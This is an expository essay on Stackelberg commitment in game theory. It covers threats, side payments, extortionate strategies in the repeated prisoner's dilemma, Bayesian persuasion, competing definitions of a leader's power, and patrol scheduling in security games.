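Because *x* can be any number, the leader can punish without limit. The floor therefore excludes nothing, and the leader gets everything it wants. A cruder rule would also work, such as *x* = 0 if *y* is exactly 5 and *x* = 100 otherwise. With the straight line, though, small departures bring small punishments, which matters if the follower makes slips or finds its best response by trial and error.

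Real followers can often leave, which also limits the leader. In contract theory, an employer has to offer terms that the worker prefers to leaving, which is called the participation constraint. Reverse Stackelberg models usually omit this constraint. If the follower in Schelling's game could leave and get 3, the leader would have to be mild with a probability of at least three quarters when the follower complies, and the leader's payoff would fall from 4.75 to 4.25.

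The floor depends on how much a punishment hurts the follower, not on how much it hurts the leader. If we replace the leader's payoff of 1 for punishing a refusal with −100, the follower still complies and the leader still gets 4. Schelling used examples like this to argue against the view that a threat must hurt its target more than its maker, and Slantchev (2014) also rejects that view in *National Security Strategy*. The harm to the leader does matter if followers make mistakes, as Schelling acknowledged. If a follower refuses by accident one time in twenty, the leader's average falls from 4 to 3.85 when punishing gives the leader 1, but to −1.2 when it gives the leader −100, in which case the leader would do better to make no threat.

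Harsher punishments lower the payoff a victim will accept, so an agent with nothing to offer can still gain from being able to do damage. Schelling roughly estimated that an ordinary high-school graduate in the 1950s had to work fairly hard to produce $4,000 of value in a year but could have destroyed a hundred times as much. Fortunately, an extortionist usually has to identify himself and get a message to his victim. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the man's sister comes to plead for him. Her visit shows that she cares and can hear a threat, so Angelo can now gain by threatening torture, and she is worse off than if she had stayed away.

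### Paying the follower

A leader can also promise money, or anything else the follower values. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders that commit to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and also to a payment that depends on the outcome. It assumes that payoffs are transferable, so each unit the leader pays is worth one unit to the follower.

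With payments, the leader can induce any action from the follower by paying enough. If the leader plays *a*, it has to pay the difference between the follower's payoff from its best response to *a* and the follower's payoff from the action the leader wants. For commitments to a single action, the leader can calculate this payment for every cell of the table, subtract it from its own payoff there, and pick the cell with the highest remainder. For mixed commitments, it can use the linear programs described above, with the expected payment as an extra unknown. The calculation becomes much harder with several followers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that finding the leader's best commitment is then NP-complete if only the leader can commit.

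Their main example shows why a leader might need both tools:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the payoffs are 0 and 2. The leader wants the follower to play Left. Committing to probabilities alone can't help, because Right is at least as good as Left for the follower in both rows, and strictly better if there is any chance of Bottom. Payments alone can't help either, because if the leader is sure to play Bottom, it has to pay the follower 2 to make Left as good as Middle, which uses up everything the leader gains.

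The leader should play Top just often enough that Middle is no better for the follower than Right. If *p* is the probability of Top, Middle is worth 2 − 4*p* to the follower and Right is worth 1 − *p*. To induce Left, the leader's expected payment must equal the larger of the two. The leader's payoff is 2 − 3*p* before the payment. After it, the payoff is *p* if *p* is at most one third, and 1 − 2*p* if *p* is higher. The leader therefore does best with *p* = 1/3 and a payment of 1 whenever Bottom and Left occur together. All three actions are then worth 2/3 to the follower, which plays Left, and the leader gets 1/3.

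The follower accepts a payment here but still ends up worse off, with 2/3 instead of 2. The payment alone can't cause this loss, because adding a payment to a fixed commitment can only raise what the follower gets from its best response. The loss comes from Top, which worsens the follower's alternatives and so reduces the payment needed to get its cooperation.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld see payments as a possible route to cooperation and mention the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A leader that cooperates can pay the follower 2 to do the same, but this leaves the leader with only 1. It does much better by defecting and paying the follower 1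 to cooperate, which is enough because the follower would get only 1 by defecting too. The payment therefore gets only the follower to cooperate, and the follower still gets 1, as it would without payments, while the leader gets 5 − 1 = 4.

To make the right offer, the leader has to know what the follower wants. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025), the players care about several goods, such as apples and bananas, and the leader does not know at the start how the follower weighs one against another. The leader can rule out some of the possible weights by seeing which offers the follower accepts or refuses. Any follower would accept an offer that improves on its alternative in every good, so the leader learns only from offers that might be refused. Srisawad and colleagues proved that one of their policies,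 which takes into account how useful the information from an offer will be later, converges to the best possible offer if the game is repeated forever. Their follower considers only the current round, so it never refuses an offer in order to get a better one later.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two players meet repeatedly, a leader can reward and punish with its ordinary moves. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of simple rules that exploit this. An extortionate strategy makes full cooperation the other player's best response while giving the leader the larger share of the surplus, which is what the players get above the payoff of 1 each from mutual defection.

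The leader needs to remember only the previous round. One of these rules, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, is as follows:

| Previous round | Probability that the leader cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 (about 0.692) |
| Only the leader cooperated | 0 |
| Only the follower cooperated | 7/13 (about 0.538) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Consider a follower that always cooperates. Only two kinds of round then occur in the long run, those in which both cooperate and those in which the leader defects alone. Let *s* be the share of rounds in which the leader cooperates. In a steady state this share is the same from one round to the next, so

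*s* = (9/13) × *s* + (7/13) × (1 − *s*).

The solution is *s* = 7/11. The leader averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the follower averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The leader's surplus is 30/11, three times the follower's 10/11.

That ratio holds whatever the follower does. Let *a* be the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the leader does, and *c* the share in which only the follower does. The leader cooperates in a share *a* + *b* of all rounds. According to its rule, this must equal (9/13)*a* + (7/13)*c*, which simplifies to

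4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*.

The leader's surplus is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c* and the follower's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times the follower's surplus from the leader's leaves −4*a* − 13*b* + 7*c*, which is zero by the previous equation. Press and Dyson derived the general result by choosing the leader's probabilities so that a certain determinant is zero, and so called these rules zero-determinant strategies.

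It remains to check that full cooperation is the follower's best response. Eliminating *c* with the equation above gives the follower a surplus of (10*a* + 15*b*)/7. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so 11*a* + 20*b* can be at most 7. The follower's surplus is 10/11 if it makes *a* as large as possible and 3/4 if it makes *b* as large as possible. No combination of the two gives more than 10/11, which is the surplus from full cooperation.

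| Follower's behaviour | Leader's average | Follower's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The leader can choose a factor other than three. With a factor of *k* and a follower who fully cooperates, Press and Dyson's formulas give average payoffs of (2 + 13*k*)/(2 + 3*k*) for the leader and (12 + 3*k*)/(2 + 3*k*) for the follower. At *k* = 1 both get 3, and one rule with this factor is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. As *k* grows, the leader's average approaches 13/3 and the follower's approaches 1, at which point the follower no longer has a reason to cooperate. This limit agrees with the condition for inducible actions, because the follower can always secure 1 by defecting, and 13/3 is the most the leader can get while a cooperating follower still averages 1.

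A leader could approach the same limit with a cruder rule, such as cooperating in slightly more than one round in three and defecting permanently after the follower's first defection. Under the extortionate rule, the follower doesn't have to work out the whole plan in advance. Press and Dyson simulated a follower that began by always defecting and then made small changes that raised its own score. In ten runs against a leader with a factor of five, they varied how easily the follower could change each part of its strategy, and every run ended with the leader at its maximum of 3.94 and the follower at 1.59. A longer memory doesn't help the follower, because for every strategy with a longer memory, one with a one-round memory gives the leader the same score.

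The only other option for a follower that understands the leader is to refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that the leader will lower the factor. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. But refusal works only if the leader can still change its rule. If the leader has set its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", the follower hurts itself without gaining anything. Irrevocability therefore removes the follower's means of bargaining, as well as making the leader's rule believable.

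Other zero-determinant rules fix the follower's average payoff whatever it does. For example, the follower averages exactly 2 if the leader cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation or a round in which only the follower cooperated, 1/3 after mutual defection, and 0 after a round in which only the leader cooperated. Press and Dyson showed that a leader can hold the follower to any average between 1 and 3 in this way, but cannot fix its own. Every follower action is then a best response, so the rule gives the follower no reason to choose one action over another.

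Extortion works badly between equals. If both players use the rule with a factor of three, each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) notes this weakness and, after a large tournament and an analysis of evolving populations, stresses that adaptability is important for evolutionary stability. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that players using these strategies could gain only a brief advantage by recognising one another, because their opponents would evolve to counteract it. These results concern populations in which nobody has a secure position as leader, so they don't weaken the case for extortion by a single committed leader facing a follower that adapts.

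Whether the follower loses by extortion, and how much, depends on which of the repeated game's many equilibria the players would otherwise have reached. The follower gains 0.91 compared with mutual defection, which players of a single round would expect. Milinski, in *Extortion*, calls the strategy prosocial because it mostly cooperates and induces the other player to cooperate too. But the follower loses 1.09 compared with mutual cooperation, which two tit-for-tat players can sustain in the repeated game.

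### Committing to what the follower will learn

A leader who cannot punish or pay may still control information. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a sender (the leader) that commits to a disclosure policy, which fixes in advance how likely each message is in each state of the world. The receiver (the follower) knows the policy, sees the message and chooses an action.

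In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full result of the investigation.

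Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows that the chance of guilt is 30/60, or exactly one half, and she convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, even though the judge knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that he designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

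The laws of probability require only that the judge's beliefs after the report average out to her belief before it. Here she believes in guilt with probability 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and with probability 0 in the other 40 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can produce any spread of beliefs that satisfies this condition. The prosecutor benefits because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when her belief reaches one half. Raising her belief from 0.3 to 0.5 wins him a conviction, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0 doesn't change the verdict, since she would have acquitted anyway. He therefore raises her belief to exactly one half, as often as he can.

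The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Out of 100 defendants, she reaches the right verdict on 30 who are guilty and 40 who are innocent, but she would also be right about 70 if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. As with the best mixed commitments, the leader leaves the follower indifferent between her options. If the prosecutor wants the judge to be 55 per cent sure when she convicts, he can still get convictions in about 54.5 per cent of cases.

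The prosecutor needs the commitment because if he could choose what to report after seeing the evidence, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore him. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers policies that bind only some of the time. The rest of the time the sender picks the message, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. If the prosecutor's investigation is genuine with a probability of at least 4/7, he can make it stricter to offset the reports he will fake, and still get convictions in 60 per cent of cases. Below 4/7, the conviction rate drops to zero, because even if the investigation is flawless, a report of guilt leaves the judge less than half sure that the defendant is guilty.

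The prosecutor also needs to know how sure the judge must be before she convicts. Robertson examined a judge for whom convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, and found that the prosecutor can benefit even if her aversion to convicting the innocent is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it. If she convicts only when she is 90 per cent sure, he can still get her to convict in a third of cases, slightly more than under full disclosure. But if he designs his investigation for a judge who needs to be only 50 per cent sure, she will never convict. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor does not know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40 per cent of them. If the judge weighs both errors equally, he can infer only that between 20 and 70 per cent of defendants are guilty. The share would be 20 per cent if she was only half sure each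 time she convicted and certain each time she acquitted, and 70 per cent if she was certain each time she convicted and only half sure each time she acquitted.

Threats and payments change what the follower gets from its actions, but only as far as the leader is able to punish or pay. Disclosure changes what the follower believes about the world, within limits set by the follower's prior belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow separate the two by not allowing the sender to make transfers or otherwise affect the receiver's payoffs.

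We can see the difference if the prosecutor bribes the judge instead of investigating. With no evidence, she expects 0.3 from convicting a defendant and 0.7 from acquitting, so a bribe of 0.4 per conviction is enough to make her convict everyone. If payoffs are transferable, the prosecutor keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the judge gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as each gets under his best investigation. But of every 100 defendants, 70 are innocent, and the judge convicts all 70 under the bribe and 30 under the investigation. The defendants are not players in the game, so neither the leader's gain nor the follower's loss includes what happens to them.

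## Whether the leader's advantage is power over the follower

Dahl's definition supports a short argument that leaders have power:

1. The leader's commitment changes what the follower does.
2. Without the commitment, the follower would not have done it.
3. An agent that gets another to do something it would not otherwise do has power over it.
4. Therefore, the leader has power over the follower.

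The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but there are reasons to doubt all three.

### Whether the leader causes the change

In the game with four outcomes, the follower plays Left if neither player can commit, and Right if it sees the leader commit to Down, so the first premise seems true. But Balzer (1992) argues in *Game theory and power theory* that game theory cannot capture power. He adopts the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's account, in which exercising power over someone means intentionally changing that person's "action-environment" in a fundamental way. An action-environment consists of the alternatives a person has, how the person understands them, and how much the person values each. In Balzer's example, a man learns of a politician's shady past and gets a job in the city administration by threatening to tell the local newspaper.

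Game theory takes the alternatives and payoffs as fixed before play begins. Balzer argues that if one player adapts to a strategy the other might use, the rules of the game, not the other player, cause the adaptation. All the strategies are available from the start, and each player chooses without knowing which one the other has picked.

In a simultaneous game, neither player knows what the other has picked, but a Stackelberg follower knows the leader's choice. Before the leader commits, the follower faces four cells of the payoff table, and afterwards only the two in the leader's row. When the follower expected Up, Left was worth 1 to it and Right was worth 0. The leader deliberately reversed those values by visibly committing to Down.

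The rules do give the leader its ability to commit. Dahl distinguishes the base of an actor's power, the resources it can draw on, from the means by which it uses them. A US president's veto is part of the base, and a threat to use it is a means. In the same way, a leader's place in the order of moves is a base and its commitment is a means. Balzer is right that the game doesn't explain where the base comes from, but this doesn't show that the leader lacks power over the follower, since the veto gives the president power over Congress even though it comes from the Constitution.

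### Whether the follower is only predictable

A leader can steer the follower only if it knows how the follower will respond. The leader might therefore resemble Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to keep to the right when they would do so anyway.

The drivers keep to the right whatever the man says, while the follower, whose rule for responding is fixed in advance, plays Right only if the leader makes Down likely enough. If the follower always played Right, a leader that knew this would play Up and get 3, its highest payoff in the table, but it would be profiting from a prediction and would have no power over the follower's choice.

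The leader therefore has no power over a follower whose action is predictable whatever the leader does, but its power increases with how predictably the follower responds to its choice. If the follower makes its best response only four times in five, it plays Right with probability 0.8 after Down and 0.2 when it expects Up. Dahl's measure, the difference between these probabilities, then falls from 1 to 0.6. The measure doesn't depend on what the leader knows. A leader that committed to Down on a whim would change the follower's behavior just as much, though any gain to the leader would be luck.

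The objection is right that the leader also adapts to the follower, which Dahl's measure leaves out. The leader commits to Down only because this follower would answer with Right. Dahl describes a company president whose new policies always get immediate compliance, but an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed every one. He requires that the powerful actor move first, partly to catch such cases. A leader does move first, but the follower's preferences existed before that move and helped determine it.

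### What the follower would otherwise have done

The second premise compares the follower's choice with what it would have chosen without the commitment. De Luca quotes a definition by Randall Bartlett that makes the comparison with what would have happened "had the first actor not existed or acted". These can be very different situations. In the duopoly, the follower produces 6 units and earns 36 under the leader's commitment, which we can compare with three alternatives:

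| Baseline | Follower's output | Follower's profit | Cut in output due to the leader | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms choose at once | 8 | 64 | 2 | 28 |
| The follower leads instead | 12 | 72 | 6 | 36 |
| The other firm does not exist | 12 | 144 | 6 | 108 |

The follower would lose 80 of the 108 to competition even if neither firm led. We should therefore measure what commitment adds by comparing it with simultaneous play, which keeps the players and their payoffs the same. The reversed order is the better baseline for measuring what a firm loses when its rival leads.

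In the game with four outcomes, this choice makes no difference. Up is the leader's best response to either column, so a follower that had to move first would choose Left, as it does in the simultaneous game. The baseline with no leader is undefined because the table lists no payoff for the follower without a leader.

The baseline matters most when a leader helps the follower coordinate with them. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. If one friend visibly commits to their favourite, the other goes there and gets 1. The simultaneous game has three equilibria, so the baseline depends on which one the friends would have reached without the commitment.

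| Baseline | Chance that the follower goes to the leader's café | Power by Dahl's measure | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the leader's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both go to the follower's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each picks its own favourite with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| The follower leads instead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether this leader helps or harms the follower depends on what would have happened otherwise. Compared with the equilibrium with random choices, in which the friends miss each other five times in nine, the leader has power over the follower and also makes it better off. But if the follower would otherwise have moved first, the same commitment halves its payoff.

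The follower's original intentions could provide the baseline. In Balzer's *A Theory of Power in Small Groups* (1992), the subordinate agent does something that it did not originally intend to do. This fits the blackmailed politician, who had no plans to hire anyone, but it fits less well when the follower knows that the leader can commit. Such a follower foresees Down and intends to play Right all along, so by this test the leader would lose its power as soon as the follower came to expect the commitment.

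### Measures that disagree

Even with the simultaneous game as the baseline, several measures of the leader's power give conflicting answers. Dahl's measure looks only at effects on behaviour. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that an adequate measure must also include costs to both sides. He called A's costs of acquiring or using its power the costs of that power. What B would lose by not complying is the strength of A's power over B. (Harsanyi developed a somewhat different measure of strength for cases where both sides can put pressure on each other.)

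We apply these ideas to three commitments in the game with four outcomes. The strength is what the follower would lose by playing Left instead of Right. In the table, the leader's cost is what the leader gives up by not playing Up for certain against a follower that plays Right, excluding whatever the leader spent on becoming able to commit.

| | Down for certain | Up with probability 0.49 | Up with probability 0.5 |
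|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's measure, for the choice of Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader's gain | 1 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| Follower's loss | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Strength of the leader's power | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cost of the leader's power | 1 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

The follower switches from Left to Right in every column, so Dahl's measure is the same for all of them. (In the last column, this assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.) The leader's gain is highest with the even mixture, but the strength of its power is highest with Down. The gain falls as the strength of its power rises because any incentive beyond what the follower needs to switch is a benefit the leader could have kept.

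The same thing happened with Schelling's threat. When the leader promised to be mild for certain if the follower complied, the follower got 4 from complying and 1 from refusing, so the strength was 3 and the leader got 4. When the leader promised to be mild with probability 0.3, the strength fell to 0.2 and the leader's payoff rose to 4.7. To win the follower away, someone else would have to offer it more than 3 in the first case, but only slightly more than 0.2 in the second. A leader that takes as much as it can from the follower is therefore easy to outbid.

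The set of inducible actions describes the leader's options before it commits. Here the set contains both Left and Right, whichever commitment the leader then makes. This is useful for comparing kinds of commitment. In Schelling's game, a leader that can commit only to actions or probabilities can induce only refusal, while one that can commit to a rule can also induce compliance. But the set does not measure what an action is worth to the leader or what the leader must give up to induce it.

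In matching pennies, the leader can induce either of the follower's actions by showing one side of its coin or the other, yet it gains nothing from any commitment. If it shows heads, it wants the follower to play heads too, but the probability that the follower does so falls from one half to 0. Dahl's measure for that response is therefore −0.5. Dahl allowed for such negative power, and gave the example of a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to stay home and mow the lawn.

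A player can also do well without power. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) describes two players dividing a cake. With probability 0.9, the first player receives all of it. Otherwise the second player proposes a division, and both get nothing if the first player rejects it. The second player proposes to keep everything, and the first accepts because it can't get more by refusing. The first player expects nine tenths of the cake, but the result doesn't depend on what it wants, so Görlach and Motz give it a bargaining power of zero. An agent's payoff is therefore poor evidence of its power. So is the leader's gain, although it does isolate the part of the payoff that comes from commitment.

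### Incentives, sanctions and control

According to the third premise, changing what another agent does is enough for power. By this standard, a customer who pays the marked price for a loaf has power over the baker, who would otherwise have kept it. Other definitions add conditions or concern something other than behaviour.

Michael Taylor, quoted by De Luca, defines power as "the ability to affect the incentives facing others" so that a certain course of action becomes rational for them. An action is inducible when some commitment makes it a best response, so any leader with a choice of inducible actions has this ability. The customer with the money has it too, so Taylor's definition is no narrower than Dahl's in this respect.

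The economist Samuel Bowles's condition, which De Luca also quotes, is much more demanding. A has power over B if, by imposing or threatening sanctions, A can affect B's actions in ways that further A's interests, while B can't do the same to A. A leader that commits to Down furthers its own interests, but it isn't obvious that doing so imposes a sanction. The follower would get 0 instead of 1 if it kept playing Left, but the leader plays Down whatever the follower does. We usually call a loss a sanction only if it depends on the conduct of the agent who suffers it. The firm that produces 12 units also makes no threat, but leaves less of the market for its rival.

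Leaders that commit to threats fit Bowles's condition better. In Schelling's game, the leader commits to being harsh if the follower refuses, and it gains when the follower complies. An extortionate leader in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also meets the condition, but only because it can't change its rule, so the follower can't pressure it by refusing to cooperate.

Bowles presents his condition only as sufficient for power, so a leader that fails it may still have power of another kind. Power also doesn't have to leave the follower worse off. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Power*, conclude that agents in competitive markets with incomplete contracts may exercise power either to the disadvantage of those without it or in Pareto-improving ways, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. In the game with four outcomes, committing to Down is a Pareto improvement on simultaneous play,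 while committing to the even mixture gives the leader more and the follower less.

Wartenberg's account asks whether one agent controls the situation in which another acts. Leaders can change all three parts of a follower's action-environment:

- Committing to Down changes the value of the follower's alternatives.
- A disclosure policy changes the follower's understanding of them, as advice can.
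- A leader could also change which alternatives the follower has, for example by setting the agenda, but in the basic model the follower's list of actions is fixed.

Whether a change is fundamental is a matter of degree, and Balzer does not say what degree is required. Reversing the follower's ranking of Left and Right should count as fundamental, at least when the stakes are high.

Wartenberg's account, as Balzer states it, also requires intention. In Balzer's example, a driver who unintentionally crashes into another woman's car and injures her may fundamentally change the injured woman's action-environment but doesn't exercise power over her. A firm that builds a large factory without thinking about its rival may cause the rival to cut its output. That is power by Dahl's measure, which doesn't depend on intent, but not on Wartenberg's account. The leader in the model always meets the intention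 requirement because it chooses its commitment to bring about the follower's response.

*Power Relations in Game Theory* (De Luca, 2023) models power as obedience, in which one player gives weight to another's payoff when choosing. A follower in a Stackelberg game gives the leader's payoff no weight, except perhaps to break a tie, so the leader has no power over it in this sense. The definition fits some real cases, such as a loyal subordinate who carries out orders against his own interests. But it also implies that the blackmailer has no power over the politician, because the politician gives him the job purely to protect himself. That seems a good reason not to require obedience in a definition of power.

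A leader that gains by getting the follower to choose differently than it would in the simultaneous game can fairly be said to have power over the follower under Dahl's, Taylor's and Wartenberg's accounts. Under Bowles's condition, that description clearly fits only if the commitment includes a threat of sanctions.

### What the leader could have done

These definitions differ on whether power must have an effect. A leader may be able to harm the follower but never do so. In the duopoly, the leader could produce 24 units, which would lower the price to the unit cost of 6 and lead the follower to produce nothing. A leader that can commit only to a quantity won't do this, because it would earn nothing too. The option therefore doesn't affect what either firm does.

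Now suppose the leader commits to producing 12 units if the follower produces nothing and 24 otherwise. The follower would lose *r*² by producing *r* units, so it stays out of the market. The leader earns 144, twice what it earned by committing to 12 units. It still never produces 24, but its ability to do so now keeps the follower out. Whether a harmful option gives the leader power over the follower's behaviour can therefore depend on whether the leader can commit conditionally.

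De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, proposes a measure that counts such options even if the leader never threatens to use them. A's potential power over B is the difference between B's payoff when A tries to help B and B's payoff when A tries to harm B, divided by the difference that all players could make together. In the duopoly, the follower would earn 144 if the leader wanted to help it and produced nothing, and zero if the leader wanted to harm it and produced 24. The leader wants neither to help nor to harm the follower, but a change in its attitude could move the follower's profit anywhere between these two values.

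A related approach counts the outcomes an agent could bring about under different preferences. Basteck and Lojkine, in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (2026, first published in December 2025 and since revised), hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary one agent's, and call the resulting set of outcomes that agent's menu. The menu measures influence separately from welfare. A slave with a benevolent master may live well, but has no influence over whether that continues. The menu measures an agent's freedom when we consider only outcomes that matter to the agent itself, and its power over others when we consider outcomes that matter to them.

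One of Basteck and Lojkine's examples resembles leadership. Three people take turns choosing one object each from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second and third both like *a* best and *c* least. The first person can have any object, so she has complete freedom. But the second gets *b* if she takes *a*, and *a* if she takes anything else, so her menu for the second person contains only two objects. Basteck and Lojkine proved that, with any number of people and objects, someone who chooses earlier can only switch a later person between two objects. Moving first can therefore give an agent complete freedom but only the smallest amount of power over each of the others.

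Basteck and Lojkine limit their theory to strategy-proof mechanisms, in which no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, so applying it to leader–follower games goes beyond what they proved. In the earlier game with four outcomes, leaving mixed strategies aside, the leader could bring about Up and Left or Down and Right, depending on its preferences. It could not bring about the other two outcomes, because the follower never answers Up with Right or Down with Left.

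The leader's menu in the simultaneous game contains the same two outcomes. If the follower knew that the leader preferred to play Down, it would play Right there too. The actual leader prefers the outcome (Down, Right) to (Up, Left), but without commitment it gets (Up, Left). Commitment therefore lets the leader choose its preferred outcome from this menu without adding any new ones. The leader would also get its preferred outcome if it could convince the follower that it had different preferences, so the simultaneous game isn't strategy-proof.

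We can do the same for the follower, with the leader's preferences fixed and the leader still committing first. The leader would commit to Up whether the follower always preferred Left or always preferred Right, so the outcome would be Up and Left in the first case and Up and Right in the second. With the follower's actual preferences, the outcome is Down and Right. The follower's menu therefore has three outcomes, while the leader's has two. By this count, the follower has more influence over the outcome, even though it moves last, because the leader plans its commitment around the follower's preferences.

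Counting, however, treats all outcomes as equally important. Görlach and Motz measure how much an agent would lose, by its actual preferences, if it acted on another agent's preferences. They divide this loss by what it would be if the agent could dictate the outcome. In the duopoly, a firm that acted on its rival's preferences would produce nothing and earn nothing, while a dictator would earn the monopoly profit of 144. Each firm's power is therefore its profit divided by 144. In the simultaneous game, this is 64/144, or about 0.44, for both firms. When the leader commits, it is 0.5 for the leader and 0.25 for the follower.

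Like the profits, this shows that the follower loses more from leadership than the leader gains. But the follower still has some power. The leader earns 72 from its 12 units only because the follower responds by producing 6. If the follower wanted something else and produced a different amount, the leader's profit would change.

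## Security games: committing to a patrol schedule

An airport police force with too few dogs to cover every terminal has to leave some unguarded, and an attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target. Security games model this with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. The defender makes a mixed commitment, fixing how often it will guard each place and drawing each day's posts at random.

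A security game has a set of targets and a smaller number of guards. A target's coverage probability is the chance that a guard is there. The attacker knows every coverage probability and picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, because each player's payoff depends on whether the target is guarded when attacked. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the attacked target is guarded, and the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if it isn't.

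These payoffs don't depend on guards at other targets, and guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game still need not be zero-sum, because an attacker may care about things that matter little to the defender, such as a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting an attack (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*).

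### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker at the large target and 1 at the small one, and an attack on a guarded target is worth nothing. If the guard covers the large target with probability *c*, it covers the small one with probability 1 − *c*. The attacker expects 4 × (1 − *c*) from attacking the large target and *c* from attacking the small one.

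| Coverage of large target | Coverage of small target | Attacker's payoff at large | Attacker's payoff at small | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The defender limits the attacker's expected payoff to 0.8 by making the two targets equally attractive. Splitting patrols evenly gives the attacker 2, which is worse for the defender than leaving the small target open every day.

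Here the best coverage happens to be proportional to the targets' values, but this isn't a general rule. Add a third target worth 2 to the attacker and keep the single guard. The defender can find the best coverage by starting with the most attractive target and working down:

1. Covering the target worth 4 half the time lowers its value to 2, level with the next target.
2. The defender then raises the coverage of both targets together, keeping them level.
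3. Lowering both to 1, the value of the smallest target, would take coverage of 0.75 and 0.5. That adds up to 1.25 guards, and the defender has only one.
4. It therefore stops at coverage of 2/3 and 1/3, where each of the two targets is worth 4/3 to the attacker.

The smallest target gets no guard because it is worth less than 4/3 even when unguarded. Covering targets in proportion to their value would waste a seventh of the guard's time there and concede about 1.71. The third step also shows that a defender with one guard cannot induce an attack on the smallest target.

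Kiekintveld and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm called ORIGAMI and proved that it finds an optimal commitment when guards can cover any single target. ORIGAMI computes coverage from the attacker's payoffs alone, regardless of how much the defender would lose from each attack.

### Turning coverage into schedules

Coverage probabilities make large problems manageable. With 100 targets and 10 guards, there are about 17 trillion ways to post the guards, and the ordinary method for mixed commitments needs a probability for each. Coverage takes only 100 probabilities, one per target, which add up to at most 10. This works because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is guarded.

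The defender still has to turn the coverage probabilities into daily assignments of guards. Suppose two guards protect targets A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Each day's assignment leaves out exactly one target, so the guards must cover B and C on 10 per cent of days, A and C on 30 per cent, and A and B on 60 per cent. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that such a mixture exists whenever each guard covers one target at a time, even if some guards can't cover some targets.

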